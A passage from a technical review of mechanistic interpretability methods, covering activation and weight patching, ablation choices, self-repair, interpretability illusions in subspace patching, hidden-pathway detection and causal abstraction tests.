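The choice of measure can change which position looks most important. Zhang and Nanda corrupted factual prompts with noise, then patched either the last token of the subject or its middle tokens. The total effect of patching the last token was 1.74 times that of patching the middle tokens when they measured probability, but 0.77 times when they measured logit difference. Meng and colleagues had singled out the last subject token using noise and probability, the combination that gave it the larger effect in this comparison.

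Both papers recommend the logit difference, but it too can be misleading. In a corrupted run, the model usually favours the wrong answer. A patch that breaks the model, making the logits of all answers more equal, lowers the wrong answer's logit and therefore looks like a partial recovery. Checking the logits of the right and wrong answers separately would expose this.

Researchers also have to decide how many layers to patch at once. Causal tracing usually restores a window of adjacent layers, and the Space Needle figures above used a window of ten. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a whole window with the sum of the effects of restoring each of its layers separately. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect of restoring the whole window was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects. The peak effect of restoring a single layer was fairly weak. As in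 the "both" network, several layers can together have an effect that none of them has alone, so a result for a window applies to the whole window, even though plots by layer can make it look like a result for the middle layer.

Ablation raises the question of what to put in place of the component's output. There are four common answers:

- Zero ablation needs no second prompt, but zero is not a neutral value for most components.
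- Mean ablation keeps what the inputs in a dataset have in common and removes what distinguishes them, although no actual input may produce the average output.
- Resample ablation uses the output from another input. Each replacement is a state the component really produces, but it carries information from the other input, so researchers average over many.
- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant leaves the model performing best. The aim is to measure the loss of information without adding damage from a badly chosen replacement.

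*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) preferred replacing a component's output with its output on another input, citing the argument that zeros and means take the model too far from states it could actually reach. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, still offers zero ablation when there is no contrasting pair of inputs, with a similar warning.

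Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, identified one way the replacement distorts the result. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies everything that remains. They tested a head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most, and the magnification occurred on 91% of them with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been pushing it up, so someone who looked only at the final logit could have concluded that the head was harmful.

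### When other components compensate

Researchers measure how much later components compensate for an ablation by comparing a head's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the head's own output raises the correct token's logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the head and let later components respond. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3.

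In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers compensate for an ablated one in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's most likely token, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how later layers' contributions changed.

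An earlier hypothesis was that models learn to compensate because they are trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

The two observed responses have different mechanisms, but ablating the original component doesn't distinguish them. Suppose that component adds x to the correct logit. In the first case, a later component adds x only when x is missing. In the second, a later component normally cancels x by adding −x, and stops when x is missing. The ablation leaves the final logit unchanged in both cases, but the network has a backup only in the first. In the second, the original component's contribution never reached the output. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to record what the later component does with and without the ablation.

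Rushing and Nanda extended the work from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to general text. They ablated each head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, and ran similar tests on other models. For many heads in later layers, the model compensated for the ablation, but the compensation was partial on average and extremely variable. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's whole contribution on another. A fixed recovery rate doesn't fit their data, so the 70% from McGrath and colleagues can't be used as a correction factor for other experiments.

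Some of this compensation involves no backup. Magnification by normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of it, although Rushing and Nanda calculated this figure as a share of the head's direct effect and treat it as only a rough indication. Another part comes from small sets of neurons that had been cancelling the head's output and now cancel less. They examined the tokens where one head in Llama-7B contributed most, and on more than 40% of these a single neuron offset at least 10% of the head's contribution. Which neuron did this varied between prompts.

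Vaidyanathan and colleagues' 2026 interaction measurements tested whether heads labelled "backup" in GPT-2 Small became more important once the name movers were ablated. The results differed between heads. One head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated. This ruled out the redundancy with the name movers that these three heads' large negative interactions had suggested.

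In the songbird experiments that Hu and colleagues cite, suddenly silencing a brain region exaggerated its importance by disturbing other circuits. Ablation in a trained network is also sudden, since the weights are fixed and nothing can relearn. In the network experiments, however, compensation happens within a single run and makes the component look less important than its direct effect suggests, so a small ablation effect may hide a large contribution. Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Rushing and Nanda describe "downstream breakage", which is closer to what happens in the birds: later components perform worse because their input is unfamiliar, so a large ablation effect may include damage elsewhere.

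Ablation can still find important components when the network compensates. If a head's effect is large and the network restores 70% of it, the remaining 30% may still stand out. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so the main ones tend to survive. Mistakes are more likely with borderline components and in claims about exactly how much a component contributes. For those claims, reporting direct and total effects together helps, as does ablating suspected backups jointly. Path patching can also help, because it sends the changed state to only one chosen downstream component, which shows whether an effect travels directly or through an intermediary.

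### Where information passes and where weights produce it

Patching the agreement head in pythia-1b shows that the subject's number passes through it, but not which weights produce the number. An earlier component may turn "key" into a signal for "singular", and the head may only carry that signal to the end of the sentence. The neuron in the "Nobel Peace" circuit raises the same issue, because restoring its activation also restores the results of earlier computation. The difference between producing information and carrying it matters to anyone who plans to change weights, although Hase and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the best place to edit is where the information appears.

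Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, address the question by copying weights instead of activations. They start with two models of the same architecture, a base model and a version that further training has taught to follow instructions. Both receive the same input. They copy one component's weights from the trained version into the base model and measure how far this moves the base model towards the trained one:

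weight effect = (F_patched − F_base) / (F_trained − F_base)

F measures how closely an internal state matches a direction associated with following the instruction. This direction is the average difference between the trained model's states with and without the instruction. The probability of one token would be a poor substitute for F because whether a model follows an instruction depends on its whole answer.

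Sun and colleagues compared weight patching with activation patching between the same two models, mainly in Llama-3.2-3B. For an instruction to write in capital letters, activation patching ranked attention heads in the middle layers highest, while weight patching ranked neurons in early layers highest. The two rankings overlapped little. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Ablating the early neurons also reduced performance, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons produce the signal and the middle heads gather and route it. As a check, they traced backwards from the 20 highest-ranked heads to the neurons that supply them. Across six kinds of instruction, these neurons overlapped with those found by weight patching by 35% on average, and by 51% for capital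 letters.

This is good evidence that activation patching and weight patching measure different things. The evidence that the early neurons are the source is weaker. Weight patching locates what further training changed, so it can miss weights the behaviour depends on if the base model already had them. The comparison between heads and neurons is also uneven, because Sun and colleagues copied all of a neuron's weights but only two of a head's four weight matrices. They left out the other two because several heads share them in some models. This could make heads look less important as sources than they are.

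Testing every neuron in the 3-billion-parameter model took about 25 hours, so the researchers mostly screened neurons with a fast approximation based on gradients. The approximation's top 1,000 neurons matched 80% of the list from exact testing in that model, but only 49% in a 13-billion-parameter model.

Copying one component's weights into the base model is a restoring test, so it can miss components that work only in combination with others. Sun and colleagues report a threshold effect in the early neurons, where removing a fairly small group can make the behaviour collapse, though no single neuron accounts for it. Some of the weights that produce the behaviour may therefore do nothing when copied alone, like component A in the network that needs both components.

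## Checking whether the intervention used the network's ordinary computation

Activation patching copies a state from one run of the network into another run where it would not have occurred. No ordinary input may produce the resulting combination of states. The patch can then give the expected answer through a dormant pathway, and a researcher who looks only at the answer will attribute it to the wrong computation.

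### A direction that works for the wrong reason

The problem is easiest to see when a researcher patches one direction instead of a whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built an example small enough to check by hand. Their network takes a number x, computes three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output therefore equals x. The value h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always 0. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

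Patching along a direction v of length 1 replaces the part of the state that lies along v and leaves the rest alone:

new state = h + (v·h_donor − v·h) v

Suppose the network receives x = 1, which gives the state (1, 0, 1), and the donor run receives x = 5, which gives the state (5, 0, 5). A successful patch should change the output from 1 to 5.

| Direction patched | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
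| h₁ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ in equal parts, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the mixed direction works as well as patching h₃, although patching h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect on the output. The two runs differ along the mixed direction only because h₁ differs. The patch turns that difference into a change in both h₁ and h₂, moving h₂ from 0, its value in every ordinary run, to 2. The output changes because it depends on h₂.

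MLP layers in transformers have plenty of room for such mixtures. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on what the layer writes. Makelov and colleagues expect a misleading direction wherever an unused MLP layer sits between two components that pass a signal through the stream. The layer's neurons read the stream, so one pattern of their activity varies with the signal. Another pattern would write the same signal, even if ordinary inputs never produce it. Adding the two patterns gives a direction like the mixed one above.

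Makelov and colleagues found one on the Mary-and-John task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use that signal to pick the other name. Earlier work on the circuit had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8, which lies between these two groups of heads. They searched in that MLP, and in the residual stream just after the layer, with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching produces a desired output. The scores show what share of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. The patches were meant to make the model prefer the wrong name, which it does on average when the score is above 100%.

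| What they patched | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without the part later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, the three results are similar. Every direction there affects some later head, so "ignored" here means the part that the three name movers do not read. In the MLP, patching the direction removes almost half of the preference, but most of this effect disappears without the ignored part, and patching all the neurons together slightly strengthens the preference for the right answer. The researchers also found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch inside a layer is poor evidence that training put the signal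 there.

The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. For 40 pairs, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, DAS found directions along which patching swapped one answer for the other, but patching the full layer barely changed the relevant logits. Patching along such a direction is closely related to making a small weight edit, which may explain why edits can succeed in layers that do not store the fact.

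### Whether to call it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". They point out that even h₃, the one direction everyone agrees is genuine, seems to fail the test of removing the ignored part. The output ignores the direction (0, −0.4, 0.8), because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Subtracting this from (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

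This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller. Even with rescaling, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. The mixed direction has the same remainder apart from its length, so it also gives 5 after rescaling (and 2.6 before). This happens because the output depends on only one direction of the state. In GPT-2's MLP layer, 768 dimensions affect the layer's output, so the test is more informative there.

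Their broader argument is about geometry. One can rewrite the small network's output as

y = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃ = x − x + x

On this description, the network copies the input to the output by two positive routes and one negative route, and patching the mixed direction changes the first of these routes. Nothing in the mathematics makes h₁, h₂ and h₃ the correct units of description. Makelov and colleagues concede this about their example and say they use the labels only for exposition.

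They still find the alternative description implausible in real models, because it would mean that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains a pair of routes that carry the signal and cancel exactly. To redescribe the real cases so that the suspicious direction becomes the genuine one, one would also have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

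Wu and colleagues also think the experimental evidence is weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They note that a score based on logits can reach about 50% when the model's probability for the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues answer that circuits often use several components for one signal, so a component that removes half the preference matters even if it can't change the choice by itself. The original preference averaged about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1, so Wu and colleagues' example with near-even odds doesn't describe this experiment well.

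The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only make the model return the donor's answer, and would probably fail on any other fact. The Mary-and-John experiment doesn't have this weakness, since it used held-out names, objects and places.

They still disagree about whether a route that has no net effect in ordinary runs counts as part of how the network computes, and more patching of the same kind won't settle that. The −8% matters for a claim of localisation because it means that the layer's ordinary variation did not carry the signal to the output, though a claim of control may not depend on which route the patch used. The practical advice is less contentious. The conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov,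 Lange and colleagues, 2024), recommends searching in the residual stream and checking more than the final output, and Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that paper and the reply.

### How patches leave the region of natural states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, study the problem more generally. They call a state divergent if it lies outside the region that natural inputs produce. Suppose a state has two coordinates and the natural states fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the disc's edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin, about 41% farther than the edge.

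The same thing can happen with any convex region except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. In such a box, each coordinate has its own fixed range, so any combination of allowed values stays inside. In every other convex region, the values allowed for one coordinate depend on the others, so some patch will produce a combination outside the region. The coordinates can be individual neurons, so patching one neuron at a time does not prevent this.

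Grant and colleagues then looked for divergence in language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing states with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses a state as a small number of active features), and a version of DAS. All three methods produced sets of states that were further from the natural states than a comparison set of natural states was. Grant and colleagues say this doesn't make the methods' findings wrong, because divergence can be harmless.

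Divergence is harmless to the output if, for example, it adds a vector v to the activation h and the next weight matrix W maps v to zero. Then W(h + v) = Wh, and nothing downstream can differ. Divergence can also be harmless if later layers depend only on a value's sign and the patch changes only its size. Whether it is harmful depends on the claim, because a change that never reaches the output can still mislead someone making a claim about a layer in between.

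In a small example of the harmful kind, a network has three neurons, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network classifies an input as A if their outputs sum to more than zero. The researcher adds the average difference between A states and B states, hoping to make the network classify B inputs as A.

| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
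| Natural A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B example plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B example plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds on both B examples. On the first, it works only through neuron 3, which no natural input activates. On the second, it works through neuron 1, which natural A inputs also activate. One vector can therefore produce the same answer through a hidden route on one input and an ordinary route on another, and a 100% success rate would not reveal this.

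Grant and colleagues also extend the example to show that a patch can have side effects that appear only in other contexts. They add a context signal and a third class, C. Without the patch, a signal below 1 cannot produce C, but with it the network outputs C whenever the signal exceeds 0.75. A researcher who tested only signals up to 0.75 would miss this side effect.

As a partial remedy, they add a penalty to DAS that keeps patched states close to the average of natural states with the intended values. A small penalty reduced divergence in the language model without reducing accuracy. In small synthetic tasks, directions found with the penalty also transferred better to new classes. They caution that hidden pathways may remain even when divergence is lower, and leave open how to tell harmful divergence from harmless.

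### Planting hidden pathways to test the detectors

In a real network, nobody knows which successful interventions used the ordinary computation, so there are no known answers to score a detector against. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created known answers by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, mostly on subject-verb agreement and on the choice between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

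Each planted unit watches one direction u in the input to a later MLP layer, at the last token:

activation = max(0, u·x − b)

They set the threshold b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore stays at exactly zero on all those prompts, and the model's answers do not change. An intervention that pushes the state past the threshold switches the unit on. Each configuration has 24 such units, half of which push towards a random answer or token. They come in four types, which differ in where the output goes:

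- Silent pathways use new neurons that write directly to the residual stream.
- Hijack pathways add their output to one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways spread it over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 existing neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so that only the combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen label an intervention by running it again with the planted pathways switched off. If it gives the intended answer only when the pathways are on, they count it as a wrong-mechanism success.

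Liu and Chen found that two common measures of how far a patched state lies from natural ones were poor at detecting wrong-mechanism successes. They scored each measure by AUROC, here the probability that it places a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success farther from natural states than a randomly chosen genuine one. Chance is 0.5, and neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task. On the pronoun task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were.

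Liu and Chen think this is probably because a planted pathway pushing towards the intended answer lets a small, ordinary-looking change tip the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. Distance also flags harmless changes. In a small synthetic network, a distance threshold that caught 90% of harmful cases also flagged about 95% of changes that had no effect on later layers.

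### Clamping later neurons to their natural range

Their alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the intervention:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer. The range runs from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile.
2. Run the intervention and note the answer.
3. Run it again, forcing every later neuron to stay within its range for that answer.
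4. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears, and divide by the typical preference on natural prompts.

If a patched agreement model answers "are", for example, the test measures how strongly it would still prefer "are" if every later neuron were limited to activity it shows in natural "are" runs. A score of 1 means that unusual activity supplied as much preference for "are" as the model typically has. The test doesn't require labels for which interventions are genuine.

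Liu and Chen also tried a version that first projects each layer's activity onto patterns found in the 30 most similar natural runs. This can detect unusual combinations of activity across neurons as well as unusual activity in individual neurons. The table gives the range of average AUROC scores across models and tasks.

| Planted pathway | Distance from natural states | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
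|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, hijack or distributed | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores for silent, hijack and distributed pathways are less impressive than they look, because these pathways drive individual neurons outside their natural range, which is what the test is built to find. For silent pathways, the natural range is zero, so clamping a neuron to it is almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen define the right answer. They describe these cases as a sanity check.

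Clamping mostly fails on in-range pathways, which are the harder test. It scored 0.94 on agreement in GPT-2 but 0.70 or less on every other combination of model and task. Projection raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen, but it was near chance on pronouns in Qwen (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57). Small differences between scores mean little. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the clamping score fell from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

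### Optimisers find hidden pathways

DAS searches for any direction that produces the intended answer, so it will use a hidden pathway if that is easier than using the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways. On the pronoun task, the pathways supplied more than half of the preference in 81–100% of DAS's successes. On agreement, this happened in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2, where the model's own signal is strong, but in 47–76% in Qwen.

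Training DAS on an unmodified model reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Liu and Chen took directions learned this way, applied them at varying strengths and added the same three types of pathway. The pathways dominated 31–60% of the successes on pronouns in Qwen. This matters for steering, which often pushes a state further than any natural input would.

They also prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions along which natural states vary most. If those directions contain the genuine signal, DAS should fail without them. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, it still succeeded on 12–26% of examples, and the planted pathways dominated in every successful case.

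Liu and Chen have tested a penalty on unnatural downstream activity, but only in GPT-2. When DAS could use the genuine signal, the penalty cut the share of pronoun successes dominated by the pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they barred DAS from using the genuine signal, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but the pathways still dominated at least 92% of those that remained.

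Liu and Chen chose the thresholds, the number of units and the strength of their outputs, so these percentages describe what happens when hidden pathways exist and can't be used to estimate how common they are. That estimate would require studying unaltered models.

### What they found in unmodified models

Liu and Chen tested full patches, average differences and ordinary DAS in the unmodified models. For every model and task, at most 0.8% of the successful interventions had an HPC score above 1, and usually none did. They then prevented DAS from using its original direction or the direction along which natural states vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, it still succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of these successes scored above 1. This suggests that the genuine signal extends over many directions, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that success outside the expected place needn't be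 spurious.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns scored above 1. All were at the last token in layer 20, where full patches and average differences produced no such cases. The interventions had driven normally active neurons outside their range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they cannot confirm the label without a planted pathway. Clamping can also make other components compensate, which may exaggerate the score.

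How much the low rates elsewhere show depends on the test's sensitivity. In models with planted pathways, a score above 1 detected 80–94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when the pathway was silent, hijack or distributed, but at most 2.6% when it was in-range. The results are therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on individual neurons leaving their natural range, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unusual combinations of neurons. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a hidden route through attention, and in the two largest models it covers only every second layer.

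### Checks an investigator can run today

Suppose a researcher has found a direction that turns "is" into "are" and wants to claim that the network ordinarily uses it. Several checks are already practical:

1. Patch the whole component as well. If the direction works but the whole component does nothing, its ordinary variation probably doesn't carry the signal to the output. Two genuine routes that cancel would give the same result, so this is a warning and not a disproof.
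2. For a direction inside an MLP layer, remove the part that the layer's output weights ignore, rescale the rest to length 1 and patch again. A large loss suggests that the original effect relied on activity with no influence of its own.
3. Look for the direction in the residual stream too. Everything passed forward at that position goes through the stream, so the signal cannot bypass the patch there as it can bypass an MLP layer. But Liu and Chen made all their interventions in the residual stream and still triggered planted pathways further on, so this removes only one source of error.
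4. Clamp later neurons to the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, and see whether the answer survives. Planting a pathway in a copy of the model shows whether the test would have caught one.
5. Repeat the intervention on prompts and contexts that played no part in finding the direction, at the lowest strength that works. This can expose a direction that fits only one pair of examples, or a side effect that appears only in some contexts.

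If a direction passes all five tests, its effect holds on new inputs and does not depend on the kinds of unnatural activity that can be detected. This supports the claim that the intervention worked through computation the network ordinarily performs, on the prompts, layers and positions tested. The support is weaker if the behaviour could depend on unusual combinations of neurons that each look ordinary, since no current test detects those combinations reliably. The five tests also don't show whether another direction or layer would have worked equally well.

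## Checking whether the chosen location or explanation is special

An intervention can work through the network's ordinary computation and still be poor evidence that the chosen location is special, because it might have worked just as well elsewhere. Researchers can check this with a matched comparison, which repeats the experiment at other locations and keeps everything else the same. Explanations also need comparisons. A researcher who thinks that a network adds numbers by carrying the one should check whether a different algorithm, or an untrained network, would have passed the same test.

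### Truthfulness at random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined the claim that a few attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, encode truthfulness. They began by repeating an existing method, inference-time intervention (ITI), with 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The dataset supplies several true and false answers to each question. ITI has three steps:

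1. Run the model on questions paired with true or false answers, and record the output of each of its 1,024 heads at the last token.
2. Train a probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and keep the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each of these heads, find the difference between its average output on true answers and on false ones. Add a multiple of this direction to the head's output while the model writes its own answers.

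Other language models then score the new answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The main metric multiplies the two scores, because a model that refuses every question gives no false answers but is useless.

Wang and Veitch compared the 16 chosen heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The chosen heads scored significantly higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This looks like the comparison that a claim of localisation needs.

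However, the probes and the steering directions come from the same activations. If a head's output barely differs between true and false answers, its probe will be inaccurate and its direction will be mostly noise. The random heads may therefore have done worse because their directions were worse, even if their locations were equally good.

To separate the two possibilities, Wang and Veitch used training to find the best edit they could for each set of heads. In each layer, the edit has the form

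new state = ordinary state + (a·o) W b

Here o is the combined output of all the heads in the layer, and W is the matrix that writes this output to the residual stream. The vector b sets the direction of the change and is zero except at the chosen heads. The number a·o sets the strength of the change, which can vary from token to token. Gradient descent adjusts a and b to make true answers more probable and false answers less probable. As an upper limit, Wang and Veitch trained a similar edit to the output matrices of the attention layers without restricting it to particular heads, which they treat as fine-tuning the full model.

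With trained edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as full fine-tuning, but so did many of the same random sets that had seemed useless before. Wang and Veitch then trained edits for 24 randomly sampled single heads. Five matched full fine-tuning, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is typical, roughly 200 of the model's heads would work on their own.

The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may affect what the model "knows" more than what it writes, but they don't consider this rigorous evidence of localisation either.

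### What a trained edit can show about location

The success of a trained edit is weak evidence about location because training can write in new behaviour. The training questions contain a lot of information about which answers are true, and the optimiser can use it to change any place that can influence later layers, even if that place had nothing to do with truthfulness before.

The single-head edits are also less local than they sound. Wang and Veitch restrict b to the chosen head, so the edit writes only through that head. But they do not restrict a, so the strength of the edit can depend on all 32 heads in the layer.

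Location still makes some difference, since only five of the 24 single heads matched full fine-tuning. Probe accuracy does not distinguish those five from the others.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* concedes that, on the narrowest reading, its result concerns only ITI and truthfulness. It argues more broadly that a single counterexample shows that a successful edit can't establish localisation by itself, whatever the behaviour. This seems right, but comparing several locations could still provide evidence. If researchers trained edits equally well at every head and only one worked, that head would be special in some way.

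Copying a natural state is a more constrained test than training an edit. When a researcher copies an agreement head's output from "The keys to the cabinet" into the model's run on "The key to the cabinet", the patch contains only what the head computed on the first sentence. Patching a random head whose output hardly differs between the two sentences will have almost no effect. If patching one head changes the verb from singular to plural and patching the others does not, this is reasonable evidence that the subject's number passes through that head. Wang and Veitch's result undermines the same inference from a trained steering vector, but not this one.

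Distributed alignment search (DAS) falls between the two. It copies natural values, but along directions trained to produce the desired answer, so it can use hidden pathways.

### Testing an algorithm as well as a place

A mechanistic explanation usually includes an algorithm as well as a location. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether both give the same answer. If they do for every permitted change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

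The usual change is an interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it has on another input. *MIB* illustrates this with the addition of two-digit numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if they reach ten, and then adds the carry to the tens digits. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a base problem, such as 17 + 25, and a donor problem, such as 30 + 47.
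2. Run the algorithm on the base problem, but with the donor's carry. The carry is now 0 instead of 1, so the algorithm answers 32 instead of 42.
3. Run the network on the donor problem and save the part of its internal state that supposedly holds the carry. Copy this part into the network's run on the base problem.
4. Check whether the network also answers 32.

An answer of 77 would mean that the patch had carried over the donor's whole answer, and 42 would mean that it had no effect. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Here is a small example with invented network answers:

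| Base | Donor | Donor's carry | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 17 + 25 | 18 + 34 | 1 | 42 | 42 |
| 31 + 42 | 17 + 25 | 1 | 83 | 73 |
| 31 + 42 | 30 + 47 | 0 | 73 | 73 |

An accuracy score means little without a baseline, such as the score of a patch that does nothing. Here the accuracy is 75%, but a patch that did nothing would score 50%, because the base and donor have the same carry in two of the four pairs.

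The carry is unlikely to have its own set of neurons, so researchers usually look for directions that encode it. DAS starts with a few random perpendicular directions at a chosen layer and token. For each pair of problems, it patches the donor's values along these directions into the base run. The proposed algorithm determines what answer the network should give after the patch, and gradient descent rotates the directions to make the network give that answer as often as possible. The researcher then measures accuracy on pairs that weren't used to train the directions.

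*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) points out that this accuracy depends only on the answer the algorithm gives after the swap, so two algorithms with different intermediate steps will get the same score if they predict the same answers on every tested pair. In the paper's own method, the researcher writes down only the possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. With the same amount of data and training, this method performs about as well on MIB as methods that require a full algorithm. Much of the algorithm a researcher proposes may therefore go untested.

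Well-chosen pairs of questions can separate some rival explanations. For example, a base multiple-choice question might label its options X, C, P and A, with the second option correct, while the donor question labels its options K, B, Q and D, with the fourth correct. After the swap, the network should answer A, the fourth label in the base question, if the swapped directions hold the position of the right answer, or D if they hold its label.

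MIB uses questions like these. In Gemma 2, DAS found directions for the position with 93% accuracy at the best layer, and directions for the label with 97%. It found much less evidence of a carry variable in addition, where accuracy was at chance in Gemma 2 and reached only 65% at the best layer in Llama 3.1. The models may not carry the one at all, or may represent the carry in a way that no set of directions can isolate.

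### Why unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm

DAS rotates a state into new coordinates and swaps some of them. Rotation is a linear operation, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows far more complicated maps, as long as they are invertible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The theorem covers interchange interventions, where the swapped values come from other inputs, and has five assumptions:

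1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Each layer's state differs for every input, so no information about the input is lost.
3. At each layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks come close to meeting these conditions. Ignoring rounding, the second condition holds almost surely for untrained transformers, and earlier work suggests that the third holds in practice for language models. The last condition is necessary because applying a map and then its inverse changes nothing, so when no values are swapped, the network's output must already match the algorithm's.

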